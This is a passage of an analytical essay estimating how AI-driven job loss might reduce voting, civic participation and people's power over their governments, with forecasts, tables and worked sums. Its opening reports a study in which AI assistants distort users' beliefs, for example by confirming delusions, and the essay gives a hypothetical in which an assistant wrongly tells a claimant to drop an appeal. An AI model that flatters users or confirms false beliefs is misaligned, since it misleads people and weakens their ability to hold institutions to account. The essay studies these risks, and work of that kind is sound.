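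Researchers usually can't tell from a single conversation what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They had other Claude models rate each conversation. The most common severe risk, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, was that the assistant might distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in roughly 5 percent of conversations about society and culture and 8 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

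Direct signs of harm were rarer. People seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and in 0.018 percent they had done something they appeared to regret. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, unless they regretted what they did. A company that trains its assistant to please people in the short term could therefore make the problem worse.

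People can come to depend on AI in this way without losing a job, and the study didn't record whether the people it covered were employed. But problems were more common among people who were distressed, isolated or going through a major life change. If unemployment puts more people in that position, it could make them rely more on AI advice. The study found only a correlation, so it can't show that this would happen.

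### How the causes could combine

Suppose the insurance company's former claims staff are still out of work when their government begins to use AI to assess disability benefits. One of them thinks the system has wrongly refused her brother. She would once have asked her union representative, but the branch has closed, so she asks an AI assistant. It tells her the decision looks correct, and she drops the matter. Hundreds of other families do the same without hearing of each other. The minister sees no protest and abolishes hearings before a human official. If the families protest later, the government may be able to ignore them because it is now funded by taxes from AI companies.

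Each step is plausible, but several could have the opposite effect. A better assistant might have told the woman how to appeal and helped her find other families with the same complaint. Losing the right to a hearing might have made people angry enough to organize.

### What would make the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet this standard by itself, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the law.

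Despair alone probably wouldn't meet it either, because demoralized people eventually die and their grandchildren will never have lost a career to AI. People can also return to politics after a long absence. Starting in the 1890s, Southern states used literacy tests and other barriers to keep Black citizens from voting. When the Voting Rights Act removed those barriers some seventy years later, many Black citizens registered and public spending changed. But they had been shut out rather than withdrawn, their churches and civil rights organizations had kept demanding the vote, and the federal government took their side. A population that had given up and let its organizations die would find it harder to return.

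The loss of skills could persist into later generations. If the last officials who can assess a claim without AI retire, nobody is left to train their successors. People could probably relearn these skills from books and AI tutors, but they might have to rely on AI to teach them how to check AI. Lost rights could be harder to recover. A parliament can abolish hearings or postpone elections while few people are paying attention, and to reverse the change, a later generation would need the consent of whoever had gained from it.

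Leverage may be the hardest to regain. If people pay little attention for thirty years while AI takes over the economy, the police and the army, their children could be well informed and eager to take part, but their strikes and tax boycotts would no longer hurt anyone. Withdrawal would then have helped cause the disempowerment, and the loss of leverage would make it permanent.

A government could test part of this in advance by switching off its automated benefits system for a week and checking whether officials can still decide claims by hand and whether claimants can still get someone to explain a refusal.

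## How large could the effect be?

If AI displaced 30 percent of adults, and they reacted as unemployed people in Britain have, national turnout would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Turnout often changes by several times that much from one election to the next. Withdrawal would cause a collapse in participation only if mass displacement affected people very differently from past unemployment.

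### The basic sum

The simplest model multiplies two numbers:

*fall in national turnout* = *share of adults displaced* × *fall in turnout per displaced person*

*Doubly disadvantaged* put the second number at about 5 percent of a standard deviation. For something people either do or don't do, such as voting, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who do it. If 70 percent of people vote, the standard deviation is √(0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.46, and 5 percent of that is 2.3 percentage points. If 30 percent of adults were displaced, turnout would fall by 0.30 × 2.3 ≈ 0.7 points, from 70 to 69.3 percent.

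The 70 and 30 percent are assumptions. The model also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who keep their jobs go on voting as before and that a displaced person reacts the same way however many others are out of work.

"Displaced" adults here are those who would have a job if not for AI. About 62 percent of American adults have a job or are looking for one, so displacing 30 percent of adults would eliminate about half of all jobs, and displacing 60 percent would leave almost nobody working.

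### How many people might AI displace?

Current forecasts are well below 30 percent. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). McCrory also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the United States by 2030. In its "modest" scenario, unemployment is 3.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent without AI. In the "extreme" scenario, AI has affected about half of the tasks that managers, professionals, and sales and office workers did in 2025. Unemployment reaches 17.9 percent among these workers and 11.9 percent overall. If wages adjust very slowly, firms lay off more people and the overall rate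 reaches 15.2 percent.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios, which leave out rapid advances in robotics. Their model also takes the supply of labour as given, so nobody in it gives up looking for work.

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls when people give up looking for work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists to forecast it. The median forecast was that participation would fall to 55 percent by 2050 if AI surpassed humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Only about 4.2 percentage points of that fall would be due to AI, and the rest to other trends such as ageing. The economists gave such rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average, but they answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and might give it a higher chance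 now.

The economists' forecasts leave a lot of uncertainty around the median. Taken together, they imply roughly a one in seven chance that rapid progress would push participation below 45 percent. Much of their disagreement is about how very capable AI would affect the economy, so faster AI progress alone would not resolve it.

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace up to 9 percent of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports. These forecasts use different measures, but all of them can be converted roughly into a share of adults:

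| Forecast or scenario | Its own figure | Adults out of work because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 3.9% unemployment | 0.1% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 4.6% unemployment | 0.5% |
| Extreme, 2030 | 11.9% unemployment | 5% |
| Extreme with very slow wage adjustment, 2030 | 15.2% unemployment | 7% |
| Goldman Sachs | 9% of workers displaced, 3% lower employment from slow hiring | 7% at most |
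| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, within five years of 2025 | 10–20% unemployment | 4–10% |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI, 2050, median | 55% participation | 4% |
| Rapid AI, 2050, one in seven chance | Below 45% participation | More than 14% |

Converting an unemployment rate means subtracting the 3.8 percent expected without AI and multiplying the result by 0.62. The last row is 62 minus 45, less the roughly three points that economists expect participation to fall anyway. The Goldman figure assumes that no displaced worker finds other work, which is too pessimistic. Joseph Briggs, the economist behind it, had earlier described these workers as being "reallocated to new positions".

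Five percent is therefore a fairly pessimistic assumption for 2030, and 30 or 60 percent would require a change that is unlikely under all of these forecasts. But most of them extend no more than a decade ahead. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. They point out that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, so new work may keep appearing. They also take seriously a scenario in which machines do everything better and more cheaply and human labour loses all its scarcity value, which is what the 60 percent case would require.

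### Turnout under different assumptions

The effect per displaced person could be larger than the British average, or it could go the other way. These are the changes in national turnout, in percentage points, for three estimates and three levels of displacement:

| Change per displaced person | 5% displaced | 30% displaced | 60% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.1 (Norway) | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
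| −2.3 (Britain) | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| −9.0 (Europe, over a year of past unemployment) | −0.5 | −2.7 | −5.4 |

The nine-point figure comes from Azzollini's European survey, and a good deal of it probably reflects selection. Even in the most pessimistic combination in the table, turnout falls from 70 to about 65 percent.

Turnout often changes by more than that for other reasons. In Britain it fell from 71 percent in 1997 to 59 percent in 2001, while unemployment was falling. In the United States it rose by six or seven points between the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Becchetti and Conzo note that turnout worldwide has declined over a longer period, from around 80 to around 70 percent.

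People also often start or stop voting. In Azzollini's British data, 16 percent of people who voted in one election did not vote in the next one they were surveyed about, and 25 percent of nonvoters did. If an extra two or three people in every hundred stopped voting, it would be hard to notice among these changes.

A fall of 0.7 points in turnout could still decide a close election if the people who stopped voting all favoured the same party. But changing one election result falls far short of a society losing control of its government.

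### How far would turnout have to fall?

The same calculation also works in reverse. Suppose turnout halved, from 70 to 35 percent, after AI displaced 60 percent of adults. If the other 40 percent still voted at the old rate, they would contribute 0.40 × 70 = 28 points. The remaining 7 points would have to come from displaced people, which means that 7 ÷ 0.60, or about 12 percent, of them would vote. Turnout among displaced people would therefore have to fall by about 58 points.

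No study of unemployment finds an effect nearly this large. It is about 25 times the British average and more than four times the largest published estimate, Azzollini's gap of about 13 points in European regions with low unemployment. If 30 percent of people were displaced and none of them voted, turnout would still be 49 percent, so it could not halve unless other people stopped voting too.

The estimate for involvement in groups is less reassuring. The Wisconsin study found that involvement dropped by about 35 percent after a layoff. If 30 percent of adults lost their jobs and reacted the same way, clubs, unions and associations would lose about a tenth of their participants (0.30 × 35 percent). If 60 percent did, the loss would be about a fifth. Many organizations could survive that, but those already struggling to fill positions such as treasurer might not.

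### The same sum for distress

Distress is a better measure of demoralization than voting is, though still an imperfect one. Suppose that without AI, 16 percent of adults would have psychological problems, the rate among people with jobs in past studies. Unemployment is estimated to raise that rate by about five percentage points among people who lose their jobs. If AI displaced 30 percent of adults, the national rate would rise by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points, from 16 to 17.5 percent. In the United States, which has about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is about four million more people in distress.

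The whole gap between employed and unemployed people is 18 points, which would give an increase of 5.4 points. The largest gap found among the long-term unemployed implies that about 41 percent of them have problems, 25 points more than people with jobs. That would give an increase of 7.5 points, or about 20 million Americans. Both higher figures include people who were distressed before they lost their jobs.

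If 60 percent of adults were displaced, about 73 percent of them would need to have psychological problems for half of all adults to have them. That rate is much further beyond the evidence than any of the increases above, though halving turnout would require a fall that is further beyond it still. Mass displacement could plausibly make tens of millions of people miserable while most of them kept voting.

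### Why the effect could be larger

People whom AI permanently displaced might react worse than the people in the unemployment studies, nearly all of whom could hope to work again. Azzollini's survey includes one group with little prospect of returning to work, people who are sick or disabled. Their odds of voting were 26 percent lower than those of otherwise similar people with jobs, enough to reduce turnout from 70 to about 63 percent. Illness itself makes voting harder, so lost hope probably explains only part of this gap.

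Other evidence suggests that staying out of work adds little to the initial effect on voting. *Doubly disadvantaged* found that the first spell of unemployment matters most. Some past job losses were also permanent in the sense that the jobs didn't come back. Lichtenberg describes how the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as secretaries and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. The American studies already include the people who held those jobs, although those people could look for other kinds of work.

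Generations who never had a job are a more serious concern, because unemployment in Britain has its largest effect on turnout at the age when people form the habit of voting. At age 20, the effect is 21 percent of a standard deviation, or about nine percentage points. If every new generation grew up without work and the gap never closed, turnout would be nine points lower once those generations made up the whole adult population. In the raw British figures, 60 percent of 20-year-olds who had never been unemployed voted, compared with around 45 percent of those who had. Even if the whole 15-point gap were causal and applied to everyone for life, turnout would fall only from 70 to 55 percent. But these young people grew up in a society where most adults worked, and there is no data on a generation that grew up in one where most adults did not.

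The collapse of shared institutions could affect people who still have jobs, as when a union branch closes. To allow for this, the model needs another term:

*fall in turnout* = (*share displaced* × *fall per displaced person*) + *fall shared by everyone*

Greece shows that the second part can be large. Between 2009 and 2015, unemployment there rose from about 10 to 25 percent of the labour force, an increase equal to roughly 8 percent of adults. If every voter among these newly unemployed people had stopped voting, turnout would have fallen by less than six points. It fell by about 14, so at least eight points must have come from other people. Unemployment may not have been the cause, however. Greeks voted three times in 2015, and many had emigrated but remained on the voting rolls. Creditors also had considerable control over economic policy, so some people may have stayed home because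 they thought their government had lost its leverage.

In Germany, by contrast, turnout rose from 76 percent in 1928 to 84 percent in July 1932, when roughly 30 percent of workers were unemployed and political parties were competing fiercely to tell people whom to blame. The Nazis became the largest party in that election and abolished free elections within a year. A country can therefore lose control of its government even when participation is very high.

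Losing a few organizers could also matter more than losing many ordinary voters. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 100 organizers each persuade 20 people to vote who would otherwise stay at home. If AI displaces 30 percent of the organizers and 35 percent of those give up organizing, the town loses about ten organizers and 210 fewer people vote. Turnout falls by 2.1 points, three times the direct effect of 0.7. The 35 percent comes from the Wisconsin study, but the numbers of organizers and voters are invented. The Swedish finding that unemployed people take part less because fewer people ask them to is some evidence for this mechanism, but not for its size.

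### Why the effect could be smaller

Azzollini's odds ratios imply that past unemployment stops lowering turnout when regional unemployment reaches about 15 percent, perhaps because people feel less shame when many others are out of work. If the same held for job loss caused by AI, the direct effect on turnout would disappear well before 30 percent of adults were displaced, though results from other studies of high unemployment conflict with this.

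Autor and Thompson also doubt that stigma would fade from politics. They argue that American lawmakers see working-age people without jobs as less legitimate claimants than workers, and they fear that a democracy might not survive if most citizens looked like claimants rather than contributors. But people without jobs would then be a majority of voters, and a party that insulted them would run a considerable risk of losing elections.

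A secure income could offset much of the effect. The Finnish basic income raised voter turnout by about three percentage points, although the American trial found little effect on participation. There would probably be enough money to provide such an income. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI makes the economy a third larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and about 9 percent of national output would be enough to keep the incomes of workers in the affected occupations where they would have been without AI. But they warn that such compensation mostly does not happen on its own, as was the case in the American towns hit by Chinese imports.

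The timing of job losses could affect whom people blame. Briggs found that firms automate most during downturns. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. AI layoffs might therefore come suddenly, in a recession, when opposition politicians are already talking about jobs. Aytaç and colleagues found that unemployed Americans return to voting under those conditions.

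The whole electorate can also become more active in a crisis. *Unemployed people and those residing in rural areas*, a press release about political participation in Europe, reports that engagement rose during the financial crisis and did not decline overall over 20 years. In Azzollini's data, turnout was 2.8 points higher in regions with very high unemployment than in those with very low unemployment. If AI caused a rise of that size among everyone, it would outweigh the British effect even if every adult were displaced, and the nine-point effect until 31 percent of adults were displaced. However, Azzollini considers the regional evidence weak.

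Free time is the least supported explanation. It may help explain why turnout rises among unemployed Norwegians, but people who lose their jobs in other countries gain just as much free time and vote less.

### Which inputs change the answer most?

Start with the basic estimate, a fall of 0.7 points, and change one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Change in national turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults displaced | 5% to 60% | −0.1 to −1.4 points |
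| Change per displaced person | +2.1 to −9 points | +0.6 to −2.7 points |
| Change shared by everyone | +2.8 to −8 points | +2.1 to −8.7 points |

The last range runs from Azzollini's regional result to the part of the Greek decline that newly unemployed people could not have caused, and neither is a reliable estimate of the effect of job loss. But a change in turnout shared by everyone changes national turnout by the same amount, while the number of jobs lost and the effect on each person are multiplied together, so a small value for either limits the effect of the other. The number of jobs AI eliminates, which most forecasts are about, makes the least difference to turnout unless the effect on each person is much larger than it has been so far.

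Researchers could measure the shared change by following people who keep their jobs in towns that lose a major employer and comparing them with similar people in towns that do not. To estimate the effect on oversight, they would also need to know how many of the people who stop taking part used to organize others.
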